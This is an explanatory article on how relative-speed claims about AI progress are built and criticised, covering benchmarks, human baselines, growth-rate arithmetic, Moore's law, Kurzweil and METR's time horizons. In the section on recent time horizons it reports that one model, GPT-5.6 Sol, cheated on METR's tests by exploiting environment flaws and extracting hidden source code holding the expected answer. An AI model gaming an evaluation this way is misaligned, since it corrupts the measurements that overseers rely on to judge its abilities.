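# Is AI progress faster than human progress? How relative-speed comparisons are made and criticised

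## What a relative-speed claim compares

A relative-speed comparison is a claim that one process improves some number of times faster than another. Such claims have become a common way to describe progress in artificial intelligence (AI). In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) estimated that AI research effort grows more than 500 times faster than human research effort. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) calculated that the cost of reaching a given test score with AI falls faster than the price of DNA sequencing, computing, lithium batteries or electricity ever did.

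Every relative-speed claim compares a quantity for AI with a process that people drive, measures both in the same unit, and infers something wider from the ratio. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the research work of all running AI systems with that of the world's researchers. They measure the AI work by the number of human researchers who would contribute the same amount, and infer that a century of technological progress could fit into less than a decade. Roodman and Bye compare how fast the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls each year with how fast the prices of older technologies fell. They infer less, and call benchmark scores an imperfect proxy for what AI costs in the market.

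Each part of a relative-speed claim can fail independently of the others. Measuring AI work in units of human researchers, for example, assumes a conversion rate between AI work and human work. A system that predicts protein shapes very well but cannot plan an experiment has no single rate, so whoever makes the comparison has to choose one.

### Benchmarks, baselines and rates

Much of the evidence on the AI side comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare AI systems. A typical benchmark is GPQA, a multiple-choice exam in graduate-level science on which a guesser would score about 25%. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) recount in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* that when researchers built GPQA in late 2023, experts with doctorates in the relevant field scored 65% and the best model scored 39%.

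That 65% is a human baseline, meaning the score (or time) of a stated group of people on the same tasks. It rises to 74% if mistakes the experts later recognised are discounted, so a model scoring 70% is above the experts on one convention and below them on the other. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes testing a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, using the same instructions and tools as the AI. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, times skilled professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, who average about five years' experience. METR (2026) acknowledged that top engineers would be faster. All these choices are defensible, but each gives a different date for when AI reaches "human level". *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed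 and colleagues, 2026) concludes that claims of human-level performance depend on both the benchmark and the sample of people.

Scores on a fixed test also run out of room. Saturation is the point at which the best systems score so high that a benchmark no longer separates them. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, turned this into a number. They take the gap between the best model's score and the fifth-best model's, divide it by the standard error of that gap to get R, and compute an index:

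S = exp(−R²)

The index is close to 1 when the gap between the top models' scores is small compared with the standard error. Suppose the best model scores 92% on an invented test of 400 questions and the fifth scores 90%. Akhtar and colleagues replace the number of questions with its square root, here 20, so that very large tests do not dominate the results. The standard error is then about 9 points, R is 0.22 and the index is 0.95, which falls in their highest band. Five models clustered at 30% would also get a high index. Akhtar and colleagues call that stagnation, and keep "saturation" for scores that also approach the highest level anyone has observed. Of the 60 language benchmarks they examined, 29 showed saturation.

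Models can outscore human experts on a test and still differ measurably from one another, so reaching human level is separate from saturating the test. Saturation complicates speed comparisons because the test's curve flattens regardless of what newer systems can do, and developers move to a harder test. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that the developers of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 report no score on MMLU, a broad exam on which several leading models have passed 90%. Once developers switch tests, the old human baseline is of little use, as Romero and colleagues point out, and somebody has to collect a new one. A long curve comparing AI with people may therefore join several tests, each with a baseline from different people.

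A rate can be stated as a growth factor or a doubling time. The growth factor is what a quantity is multiplied by in a year, so 4% growth is a factor of 1.04. The doubling time is how long the quantity takes to double, and a doubling time of d months corresponds to a yearly growth factor of 2^(12/d). The same trend can give quite different impressions depending on which is used. METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system completes with a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR's older estimate was that the time horizon doubled every seven months, which is a growth factor of about 3.3. *METR Time Horizons*, an online commentary on the 2026 update, puts the recent pace at about 10 times a year, or one doubling every 3.6 months. By comparison, a workforce that grows by 4% a year takes nearly 18 years to double.

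### Three meanings of "faster"

People who call AI "faster" may mean that it does a task in less time than a person, that it is improving at the task more quickly than people or earlier tools ever did, or that it is changing the world more quickly than previous technologies did.

The time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an AI system can complete, though it is easily mistaken for a measure of how fast the system works. A two-hour horizon means that the system succeeds half the time on tasks that take a human expert two hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that AI systems are typically several times faster than a person on the tasks they complete, largely because AI agents (systems that carry out a task in many steps) take fewer actions and often write code in one go. Burnell and colleagues also want response speed measured separately from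 ability, since speed depends partly on hardware and network connections.

An invented case separates all three meanings. A translation office employs someone who needs twenty minutes a page.

- The office tries a program that finishes a page in two seconds. The output is as bad as it was five years ago, and the translator spends twenty-five minutes repairing each page, so the office drops the program. It was far faster at the task, it was not improving, and it changed nothing.
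- Suppose instead that the program needs a whole day per page, but that the share of usable pages has doubled every year, from 2% to 16% in three years. No translator ever improved at that rate. The program is still slower than the translator and usually wrong, and no office has a reason to buy it.
- Now suppose that the program takes half an hour a page and that nobody has improved it in years. Its pages are good enough, it costs almost nothing, and it runs overnight. Within two years every translation office in the country has reorganised its work around it, sooner than those offices took up the word processor.

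Real claims are seldom this simple, and even those that compare only elapsed time need careful reading. Margondai and colleagues discuss a widely repeated claim that AI models complete professional tasks about a hundred times faster and more cheaply than experts. The figure covers only the time and cost of running the model. It leaves out the work of specifying the task, checking the result and fitting it into the expert's wider work, which decided the comparison in the translation office example.

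### The human side of the ratio

Writers put at least five different things on the human side:

- A fixed expert score, as on GPQA. Margondai and colleagues describe this as a baseline that "does not improve at all". Its growth is zero by construction, so no ratio of speeds exists, and the most one can report is how long AI took to get from well below the experts to their level. They put that at one to two years in repeated cases.
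- The number of researchers, which MacAskill and Moorhouse take to grow by about 4% a year. A headcount leaves out how much each researcher gets done, although they do include average productivity in their definition of human research effort.
- The cost curve of an older technology. Here the choice of years matters a good deal: Roodman and Bye's comparison with electricity covers the century up to 1973.
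- A field's output of results. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold has predicted more than 200 million protein structures, in some ways achieving what MacAskill and Moorhouse say would have taken experimental methods millions of researcher-years. "In some ways" carries weight in that sentence, because a predicted structure is not an experimental one.
- The adaptation of institutions. MacAskill and Moorhouse write of "asymmetric acceleration": technology speeds up while human thought and political schedules do not. They ask the reader to imagine the last century's technological change with everyone awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Numbers are hard to come by. Margondai and colleagues take it as a sign of lagging adaptation that half of American adults are more concerned than excited about AI, up from 37% in 2021, but worry is a weak gauge of how quickly an institution adapts.

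These comparators change at different rates. An expert score is fixed, a workforce grows slowly, and the price of DNA sequencing fell very steeply. A large ratio against one therefore does not imply a large ratio against another.

The AI side of the comparison also depends on people. Engineers design the models, investors pay for them, and chip factories supply the hardware. Some of AI's apparent speed therefore comes from increased spending. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that AI research effort grows 25-fold a year, with a factor of 2.5 coming from having more hardware to run the models on.

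The share of AI development done by AI itself is changing quickly. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, reports that before June 2026 coding agents in the company's research organisation ran for fewer total hours than people there worked. By mid-August the agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Running time is an input, however, and people remained closely involved. Over half of the agents' successes on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours included at least one human intervention. People also set the research priorities and decided whether to scale up a system, and OpenAI names computing power as another limit on progress. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reported in November that agents at OpenAI completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own, while the company still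 described humans as central to AI development.

For now, comparing AI progress with human progress means comparing two human-driven processes, the first of which has an unusual amount of money and computing power behind it. Human progress also depends partly on AI, since researchers on that side increasingly work with it. The contrast would become real if AI did most of its own development, with each generation of systems speeding up work on the next. MacAskill and Moorhouse give roughly even odds that such a loop would make progress in AI software accelerate.

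### Moore's law and accelerating returns

Moore's law is the usual yardstick for fast technical progress, but it is less definite than it looks. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Moore (1965) was writing about cost. Putting more components on a chip lowers the cost of each one, until faulty chips cancel the saving. In 1965, the cost per component was lowest at about 50 components per chip. Moore observed that this number had been doubling roughly every year and expected it to reach 65,000 by 1975. In 1975 he slowed the forecast to a doubling every two years, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965* entry on the law.

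Popular versions of Moore's law often give the doubling time as eighteen months. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, uses that figure in a passage from his essay *Three Observations* quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. He compares it with the cost of a given level of AI, which he says falls about tenfold every year. Moore's law implies growth by a factor of 2 a year in its 1965 version, 1.41 in its 1975 version and 1.59 in Altman's. Moore also forecast in 1965 that the cost per component would fall to a tenth in five years, a factor of 1.58 a year, which is the right kind of figure for comparing prices. Tenfold a year is much faster than any of these. But Altman also says that Moore's law "changed the world" at its pace and that AI's trend is "unbelievably stronger", which treats a rate of improvement as a measure of how much the world will change.

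Many of today's comparisons descend from a larger claim in Kurzweil's *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001). Kurzweil, an inventor and writer on technology, argued that the rate of technological progress grows exponentially because the best methods of one stage are used to build the next, and that when one method reaches its limits, another takes over. He counted integrated circuits, which Moore's law describes, as the fifth such method in computing, after mechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and single transistors. He preferred to track computing speed per dollar, which he estimated had doubled every three years early in the twentieth century and was doubling every year by 2001.

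Kurzweil's best-known figure is that the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years of progress "at today's rate". This can be reconstructed by assuming that the rate of progress doubles every decade. The first ten years then count at twice the 2001 rate, the next ten at four times, and so on up to 1,024 times in the last decade, for a total of 20,460 years. The same assumption gives his other figure, a century of progress in the first 25 years, with 20 years' worth in the first decade, 40 in the second and 40 in the five years after that.

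The weak point of these comparisons is their unit, the "year of progress", which, unlike computing speed per dollar, nobody can measure directly. Kurzweil's claim that the overall rate of progress doubles every decade depends on his judgement of which events in the history of technology count as major shifts and how far apart they fell. MacAskill and Moorhouse's "century in a decade" uses the same unit, but they try to make it less subjective by tying progress to the amount of research effort, since researchers can at least be counted.

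## How two growth rates become one ratio

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives the arithmetic behind its best-known ratio in a footnote: "25x growth is 600 times faster than 4% growth." The 25x is the yearly growth in AI research effort, and 4% is the paper's highest figure for human researchers. Multiplying by 25 in a year is growth of 2,400%, which is 600 times 4%.

That division is valid, but other reasonable ways of dividing the same two rates give 24, 82 or 94. A reader who sees only "600 times faster" cannot tell which method the writer used.

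### Why the length of the period matters

The log growth rate is the natural logarithm of the growth factor. It is ln 25, or 3.22 a year, for AI research effort and ln 1.04, or 0.0392 a year, for human research effort. Dividing the first by the second gives 82. Doubling times give the same ratio, because a doubling time is ln 2 divided by the log growth rate. AI research effort doubles in 79 days and human research effort in 17.7 years, which is 82 times as long.

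The ratio compares how long human and AI research effort take to grow by the same factor. AI research effort grows 25-fold in one year. At 4% a year, human research effort would take 82 years to do the same. AI research effort is therefore growing 82 times as fast, just as a train that covers a route in half the time is twice as fast.

A ratio of percentages has no such fixed meaning, because it changes with the period:

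| Period | Growth of AI research effort | Growth of human research effort | Ratio of percentages | Ratio of log rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 0.886% | 0.0107% | 82 | 82 |
| Month | 30.8% | 0.327% | 94 | 82 |
| Quarter | 124% | 0.985% | 125 | 82 |
| Year | 2,400% | 4% | 600 | 82 |
| Decade | 9.5 quadrillion % | 48% | 200 trillion | 82 |

Every row describes the same two processes, and the differences come from compounding, or growth on top of earlier growth. Twelve months of 30.8% growth add up to about 370% without compounding and about 2,400% with it. Human research effort grows so slowly that compounding hardly matters. Twelve months at 0.327% add up to 3.9% without compounding and 4% with it. Lengthening the period therefore raises the fast rate much more than the slow one.

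In symbols, let AI research effort grow by a factor g a year and human research effort by a factor h. Over t years the factors are gᵗ and hᵗ, and the two ratios are:

Log rates: (t × ln g) / (t × ln h) = ln g / ln h

Percentages: (gᵗ − 1) / (hᵗ − 1)

The length of the period, t, cancels in the log ratio but not in the ratio of percentages, which approaches the log ratio only as t shrinks towards zero. Apart from a constant multiplier, which would also cancel, the logarithm is the only measure that counts steady growth over t years as exactly t times the growth over one year, as people normally expect of a speed.

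The figure of 600 is the ratio of what AI and human research effort would each add in a year if they started that year equal. AI would add 24 times the starting amount and humans 0.04 times, so AI would add 600 times as much. This is relevant to the paper, which is mainly concerned with what happens once AI matches human researchers. But the ratio holds for that year only. In the following year AI would add more than 14,000 times as much as humans, although neither growth rate had changed.

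A third convention divides the growth factors. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, compares the capacity to run AI agents, which grew 4.6-fold, with raw computing capacity, which grew 2.6-fold, and describes the growth as nearly twice as much. Dividing 4.6 by 2.6 gives 1.8, whereas log rates would give 1.6 and percentages 2.25. The 1.8 is useful because it measures how much more agent work each unit of computing capacity could support after a year. For research effort, the same method gives 25/1.04, which means AI research effort becomes 24 times larger relative to human research effort in a year. The result depends on the period, so over two years it would be 578.

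The choice between percentages and log rates makes little difference when growth is slow. Growth of 4% a year is twice as fast as growth of 2% when measured in percentages and 1.98 times as fast when measured in log rates, so economists comparing two countries seldom need to say which they are using. AI trends are fast enough for the choice to matter. When the doubling time of METR's time horizon fell from seven months to 3.6, growth became about twice as fast in log rates but about four times as fast in yearly percentages.

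### When the convention changes the conclusion

MacAskill and Moorhouse also give ratios for slower and faster futures. They call AI research effort 100 times faster than human research effort if it grows fivefold a year, and at least 1,000 times faster if it grows at least 50-fold. The log ratios are 41 and 100. Their convention makes the fast future look ten times as fast as the slow one, although AI research effort reaches any given multiple of its starting level only about 2.4 times as quickly.

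The convention matters more when they consider a slowdown. They conclude that even if AI progress slowed by a factor of 100, the combined research effort of people and AI would still grow far more rapidly than before. Dividing 2,400% by 100 leaves growth of 24% a year. If AI and human effort were equal by then, the total would grow by 14% a year, much faster than the 4% at which human research effort grows now, so the conclusion holds. Dividing the log rate by 100 instead leaves 0.032, or growth of 3.3% a year. That is slower than human effort already grows, so the total would grow by less than 4% and the conclusion fails.

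The second meaning is more natural, because a process running at a hundredth of its former speed should take a hundred years to do what it used to do in one. At 24% a year, AI research effort would grow 25-fold in 15 years. This objection does not affect the paper's main argument, which uses the total growth in research effort over a decade and does not depend on the ratio.

Large ratios are also very sensitive to the slower growth rate. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that growth in the number of researchers is ultimately limited by population growth, which is about 1% a year and declining. If human research effort grew by 1% instead of 4%, the ratio of percentages would rise from 600 to 2,400 and the log ratio from 82 to 323, even though AI would be improving no faster. As growth in human research effort approaches zero, both ratios grow without limit.

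### Falling prices

Prices add another choice, because a writer can report the fall in price or the rise in what a dollar buys. Epoch AI estimates from five benchmarks that the lowest cost at which any available model reaches a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year. That is a 92% annual fall in price, or a 1,200% annual increase in output per dollar.

Roodman and Bye say this is four times faster than the fall in the price of DNA sequencing, six times faster than for computing, 18 times faster than for lithium batteries and 54 times faster than for electricity. These look like ratios of log rates, which the battery figure can be used to check. TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026) reports from the same research that lithium batteries became about 100 times cheaper between 1991 and 2024. Their log rate is therefore ln 100 divided by 33 years, or 0.14 a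 year. The rate for AI is ln 13, or 2.56 a year, which is 18 times as high. Dividing the yearly percentage falls would have given 7, and dividing the yearly gains in output per dollar would have given 80. The computing figure also fits, since a fall of hundreds of billions of times over about 60 years gives a ratio of log rates of roughly six.

On this reading, electricity's log rate was 2.56/54, or about 0.047, which means a price fall of some 4.6% a year. That figure is worked backwards from the ratio, not taken from electricity prices, but it is good enough to show how far the conventions differ:

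| What one divides | AI | Electricity | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly percentage falls in price | 92% | 4.6% | 20 |
| Log rates | 2.56 | 0.047 | 54 |
| Yearly percentage gains in output per dollar | 1,200% | 4.9% | about 250 |

Only the log ratio is the same whether one measures price or output per dollar, because inverting a fraction changes only the sign of its logarithm.

Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, also expresses the fall in AI prices as about 47% every three months. If the price of DNA sequencing fell a quarter as fast in log terms, it dropped by about 47% a year, so it took twelve months to fall by the same proportion as AI prices did in three.

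Percentage falls are also a flawed measure of speed because they cannot exceed 100%. Against electricity's 4.6%, no technology could have a ratio above about 22, even if its price fell a millionfold every year. The same limit affects long price histories. *The price of lighting has dropped over 99.9% since 1700* (Ortiz-Ospina and Arriagada, 2026) tracks the cost of a million lumen-hours of light in Britain, adjusted for inflation. It fell from about £34,000 in the early fourteenth century to £2.15 in 2023, a 16,000-fold fall. As a percentage, that is 99.994%, barely distinguishable from the 99.9% for a thousandfold fall.

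The log rate is an average, so it hides changes of pace like those in the lighting data. Light cost £10,000 to £15,000 in the eighteenth century, only two or three times less than 400 years earlier, and nearly all of the 16,000-fold fall came afterwards. AI prices fall roughly 190 times faster than lighting prices did over the whole record, but about 80 times faster than lighting prices have since the eighteenth century.

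Writers can mix conventions within a single article. Roodman and Bye report that the price of a newly reached level of performance falls by 66% a quarter at first and by 32% a quarter two years later. They describe the later fall as "half as fast", which compares the quarterly percentages. In log terms, the convention that fits their comparisons with other technologies, it is a little over a third as fast. Their own yearly figures are a 75-fold fall at first and a 4.7-fold fall later. Dividing the corresponding percentage gains in output per dollar would make the later fall about a twentieth as fast.

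### Which quantities allow "times faster"

When progress is measured in test scores, rather than in dollars or researchers as above, there may be no definite answer even to the question of which process is faster. Raising accuracy from 90% to 99% increases the number of right answers by only 10%, but it cuts the number of mistakes by a factor of ten.

Suppose a program that reads X-rays improves from 90% to 99% accuracy in a year, while a class of trainees improves from 50% to 75%. If we count right answers, the trainees improved by a factor of 1.5 and the program by 1.1, so the trainees improved about four times as fast in log terms. If we count mistakes, the trainees halved theirs and the program cut its own to a tenth, so the program improved more than three times as fast on the same log scale. The scores don't determine which count to use, though a hospital that has to pay for the consequences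 of each mistake would probably prefer the second.

"Times faster" works most simply for quantities with a true zero and equal units, such as money, time and counts of things. Converting dollars to yen multiplies every price by the same number, which leaves growth factors unchanged. A test score of zero seldom has as clear a meaning as a price of zero. On GPQA, where guessing earns about 25%, a model that goes from 30% to 60% has doubled its score, but measured from the guessing level it has gone from 5 points to 35, a sevenfold rise. Adding a hundred easy questions that every model gets right would change the growth factor again.

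Elo ratings, which chess organisations use to rank players, have no true zero. Only the difference between two ratings affects the predicted result. A player rated 200 points above an opponent should take about 76% of the available points, whether the ratings are 1,200 and 1,000 or 2,800 and 2,600. Adding 1,000 to everyone's rating would change no prediction, but a rise from 1,000 to 2,000, which looks like a doubling, would become a rise from 2,000 to 3,000, which looks like a 50% increase.

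Gains in Elo points are easier to compare. Every 400 points multiplies a player's odds against a fixed opponent by ten, so the rating already behaves like a logarithm of those odds. If a chess program gains 100 points a year and a human player gains 10, the logarithm of the program's odds grows ten times as fast. This assumes that the Elo formula holds over the whole range and that the comparison is about odds of winning. Comparing the quality of moves would require another measure.

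AI research effort nominally passes the test when measured as a number of researchers. But if the conversion rate between AI work and human work changes as AI systems improve, some of the measured growth comes from the change in that rate.

### Fast growth from a small base

A growth rate doesn't show the size of what is growing. If AI systems did the work of 1,000 researchers alongside ten million human researchers, 25-fold AI growth in a year would add the equivalent of 24,000 researchers, while 4% growth among the humans would add 400,000. Total research effort would grow by 4.2% instead of 4%.

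MacAskill and Moorhouse take account of this, and expect overall research effort to speed up greatly only once AI's share starts to rival the human one. As an illustration they imagine 100,000 AI researchers of expert level alongside roughly ten million human researchers. With their growth rates, one can work out when AI would catch up. After t years the two are equal if:

100,000 × 25ᵗ = 10,000,000 × 1.04ᵗ

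Dividing both sides by 100,000 and by 1.04ᵗ leaves:

(25/1.04)ᵗ = 100

so that

t = ln 100 / (ln 25 − ln 1.04) = 4.61 / 3.18 = 1.45 years

AI research effort would equal human research effort after about 17 months, at nearly 10.6 million researchers each. After two years, the totals would be 62.5 million for AI and 10.8 million for humans.

The growth rate affects the time needed to catch up more than the starting number does. Starting with 1,000 AI researchers instead of 100,000 doubles the wait to 2.9 years, and starting with one extends it to about five. If the 100,000 grew fivefold a year, they would also need 2.9 years. At 24% a year, the milder version of a hundredfold slowdown, they would need 26 years, and at 3.3% they would never catch up.

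The date of overtaking depends on the starting gap and the difference between the log rates, not on their ratio. Cutting human growth from 4% to 1% quadruples the "times faster" figure, as above, but makes the overtaking happen only about five days earlier. Conversely, a quantity growing by 0.8% a year grows about 80 times faster than one growing by 0.01%, nearly the same log ratio as between AI and human research effort. If it started at a hundredth of the other's size, it would take 585 years to catch up.

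## Measuring AI's speed by test scores and task length

Comparing AI with a fixed expert score can show only how long AI took to reach that score, not how many times faster than humans it improved. METR's time horizon instead measures AI performance in hours of human work. Hours have no upper limit, so unlike a percentage score, they can show a growth rate.

### Time to cross a human baseline

GPQA is the usual example. Margondai and colleagues report that leading models passed the experts' score of 65% within about a year of the exam's creation. They give 39% for the best model in December 2023 and 87.7% for OpenAI's o3 a year later. At a steady pace, a model would go from 39% to the experts' score in about six months, and to their corrected score of 74% in about nine. Epoch AI later audited a subset of the questions and found the large majority valid, so bad questions don't explain the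 rise in scores.

Test designers have considerable control over how large a gap AI has to close. They want questions that current models get wrong, because a test that every model passes cannot rank them. On GPQA, the best model initially scored 14 points above chance, while experts scored 40 points above chance. With a harder test, AI would probably have taken longer to close the gap, even at the same rate of progress.

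Crossing times can also be measured only for tests that AI has already passed. Margondai and colleagues put the usual crossing time at one to two years, but specify that this holds where crossings happen. Leading systems scored under 5% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of unfamiliar reasoning puzzles, when it appeared in 2025, and the best commercial systems still scored far below people at the end of that year. An average of crossing times calculated then would have been too short because it would have had to leave out ARC-AGI-2.

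Test scores also distort the pace of progress. Suppose a model's odds of answering correctly start at 1 to 8 and double every six months. Its scores at six-month intervals are 11, 20, 33, 50, 67, 80, 89 and 94%. Progress appears to speed up and then slow down, with gains rising from 9 points to 17 and then falling to 5, although the odds double every time. By then developers have moved to a harder test, on which the same model may score 11% again.

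### Who the humans were and what they could use

A human baseline depends on people's tools and time as much as on their expertise. Margondai and colleagues describe a study in which an AI system correctly diagnosed 80 to 85.5% of 304 difficult published cases, while 21 physicians averaged 20%. The physicians were generalists who were not allowed to use search engines or consult colleagues, so their average is a poor guide to how a hospital would have done with the same patients.

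Whether AI or humans score higher can depend on the time limit. On RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering problems in machine learning, the best AI agents scored about four times as high as human experts when both had two hours. With 32 hours, the humans scored twice as high as the agents.

Human testers may also have little reason to persist. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the organisation addressed this in its newer test, a set of unfamiliar games, by paying participants $115 for a 90-minute session and $5 for each game they completed. They attempted about nine games a session, or one every ten minutes.

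The International Mathematical Olympiad avoids some of these difficulties because its problems are new each year and its contestants all work under the same rules. Google DeepMind's systems reached silver-medal standard in 2024 with 28 of 42 points, but experts first had to translate the problems into a formal language, and the computation took days. In 2025 the company's Gemini Deep Think scored 35 points, enough for gold, working in ordinary language within the contestants' time limit. The score rose by only a quarter, but it doesn't measure the move to ordinary language or the shorter working time, which were much of the year's progress.

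### How METR calculates a time horizon

Kwa, West, Becker and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the time horizon with 170 tasks, mostly in software and research engineering. METR has since enlarged the set, but the method is the same:

1. METR pays professionals to attempt each task with broadly the same instructions and tools as the AI, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs two hours and another eight, the task counts as four hours long. Where METR has no usable times, it estimates the length.
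2. Each model attempts each task several times, and METR marks every attempt as a pass or a fail.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the length of the task.
4. The task length at which the curve passes through 50% is the model's time horizon.
5. METR plots the logarithm of the horizon against each leading model's release date and fits a straight line. The slope gives the doubling time.

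The curve in the third step is a logistic curve, which falls from near 100% on very short tasks to near zero on very long ones. METR (2026) gives a formula that simplifies to:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the length of the task, h is the 50% time horizon and β sets how steeply p falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, t/h is 1 and p is 50%, whatever the value of β.

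A model with a two-hour horizon may always succeed at some two-hour tasks and always fail at others, rather than having an even chance on each. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

METR measures task length in human time, but its human baseline is as fixed as GPQA's. If METR timed the same professionals again with help from today's coding agents, the task lengths would shrink, and so would every model's horizon, even though no model had become worse. METR also thinks its times are probably too long for someone who already knows a project, and suggests reading a two-hour task as two hours' work for a new hire or a freelancer.

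### The pace since 2025

Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. More recent estimates of the doubling time are shorter. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put it at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that METR's fit for models since 2023 gives 129 days, with an interval of 104 to 158. At 129 days, the horizon grows by a factor of about 7 a year, with a range of 5 to 11 across the interval.

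METR published its newest results in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the results show the horizon still doubling about every 3.6 months, with GPT-6 Astra able to finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

| Model | Estimate published | 50% time horizon |
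|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 h 17 min |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | 2 h 42 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | 4 h 50 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 h |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | 11 h, 71 h or over 270 h |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | about a working week |

The entry for GPT-5.6 Sol is odd because the model cheated. It exploited flaws in the test environment more often than any public model METR had evaluated with its standard setup, and in one task it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR (2026) estimates 11.3 hours if those attempts count as failures, 71 hours if they are discarded and over 270 hours if they count as successes. METR considers none of these estimates robust.

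Even without cheating, performance on the longest tasks is hard to measure because there are so few of them. Of the 228 tasks in the set that METR introduced in January 2026, 31 take eight hours or more, and METR (2026) had timed people on only five of those. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that set. Cotra (2026) noted in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. When METR left out the tasks it had made public, the estimate dropped from 12 hours to just over seven. Anthropic said it had not trained on those tasks, and METR suspects that the drop simply shows how much a few tasks can affect the estimate.

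*How to game the METR plot* had earlier made much the same complaint about shorter tasks. It points out that the range from one to four hours, where the best models of 2025 fell, contained only 14 tasks, all on publicly known topics. A developer could raise its model's horizon, perhaps without meaning to, by training on those topics. The November update added tasks far longer than the old ones, which helps at the top of the range, but timing people on longer tasks costs more.

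The human times are noisy as well. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of its own estimates fall within a factor of four. It expects most of the longest listed task lengths to be overestimates, since extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated.

These errors affect the horizons much more than the growth rate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with the uncertainty in human times included. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. An error that makes every task look twice as long doubles every horizon without changing the growth rate. An error that grows with task length would change the growth rate, and ErnestScribbler could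 not rule out that METR had introduced one by giving the harder tasks to stronger people.

### Reliability and range

A model that fails half the time is of little use for work that nobody checks. Margondai and colleagues cite a 2025 analysis by the philosopher Toby Ord, who found that METR's data fit a model of exponential decay and that the 80% horizon is roughly four times shorter than the 50% one. In the simplest version of that model, an agent runs the same risk of a fatal mistake in every minute of a task. METR's logistic curve gives a factor of exactly four when β is 1. For a model with a 12-hour horizon, the two curves imply:

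| Required success rate | Constant risk of failure | Logistic curve, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12 h | 12 h |
| 80% | 3 h 52 min | 3 h |
| 90% | 1 h 49 min | 1 h 20 min |
| 99% | 10 min | 7 min |

METR replies that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at very similar rates. The 80% horizon is consistently a quarter as long, so it reaches any given length two doublings later, which is about 14 months on the old trend and about seven at the recent pace. The objection therefore affects estimates of what a model can do today far more than estimates of the speed of progress.

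The 50% horizon is not always four times the 80% horizon, however. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's 80% horizon at little more than an hour, about a tenth of its 50% horizon. METR traced part of this gap to the model's occasional failures on very easy tasks, which flatten the whole fitted curve. It then refitted the curve as if Opus 4.6 had passed every task under 15 minutes. Although this change only improved the model's results, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, while the 80% horizon rose to just over two hours, which brought the ratio close to Ord's.

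Nobody has a good measurement of a model's 99% time horizon, the length of task it can complete 99% of the time. METR estimates that it would need about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths, with almost no faulty ones. If 2% of the tasks were impossible to pass, every model's 99% horizon would come out as zero.

The other common objection is that the tasks come mostly from software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and have clear instructions and answers that a program can check. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields but different horizons, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. The similar trends are some evidence that the growth rate applies more widely, but a claim such as "AI can do a week's work" holds only for the kind of work tested.

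METR's November update included some tasks that call for judgment, such as designing new tests of AI. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the models' designs useful. It also reports that newer models reach "borderline above the bar" on this kind of task, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. These ratings show progress, but they can't be used to calculate a doubling time.

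### Exponential growth or a slowing curve

Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026) that METR's data fit a slowing curve at least as well as an exponential. They fitted an S-shaped curve to 15 leading models and found that growth in the time horizon, measured in hours gained per month, had already peaked on 6 June 2025.

The result from Ge and colleagues depends partly on how they measured error. METR fits its trend to the logarithm of the horizon, so an error of a factor of two counts equally for an old model and a new one. For the S-shaped curve, Ge and colleagues minimised the error in the horizon itself. GPT-2 could manage only tasks of about two seconds, according to the newsletter Understanding AI, so a curve that overestimated its horizon a hundredfold would be off by little more than three minutes. As a result, the curve depends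 almost entirely on the last few models.

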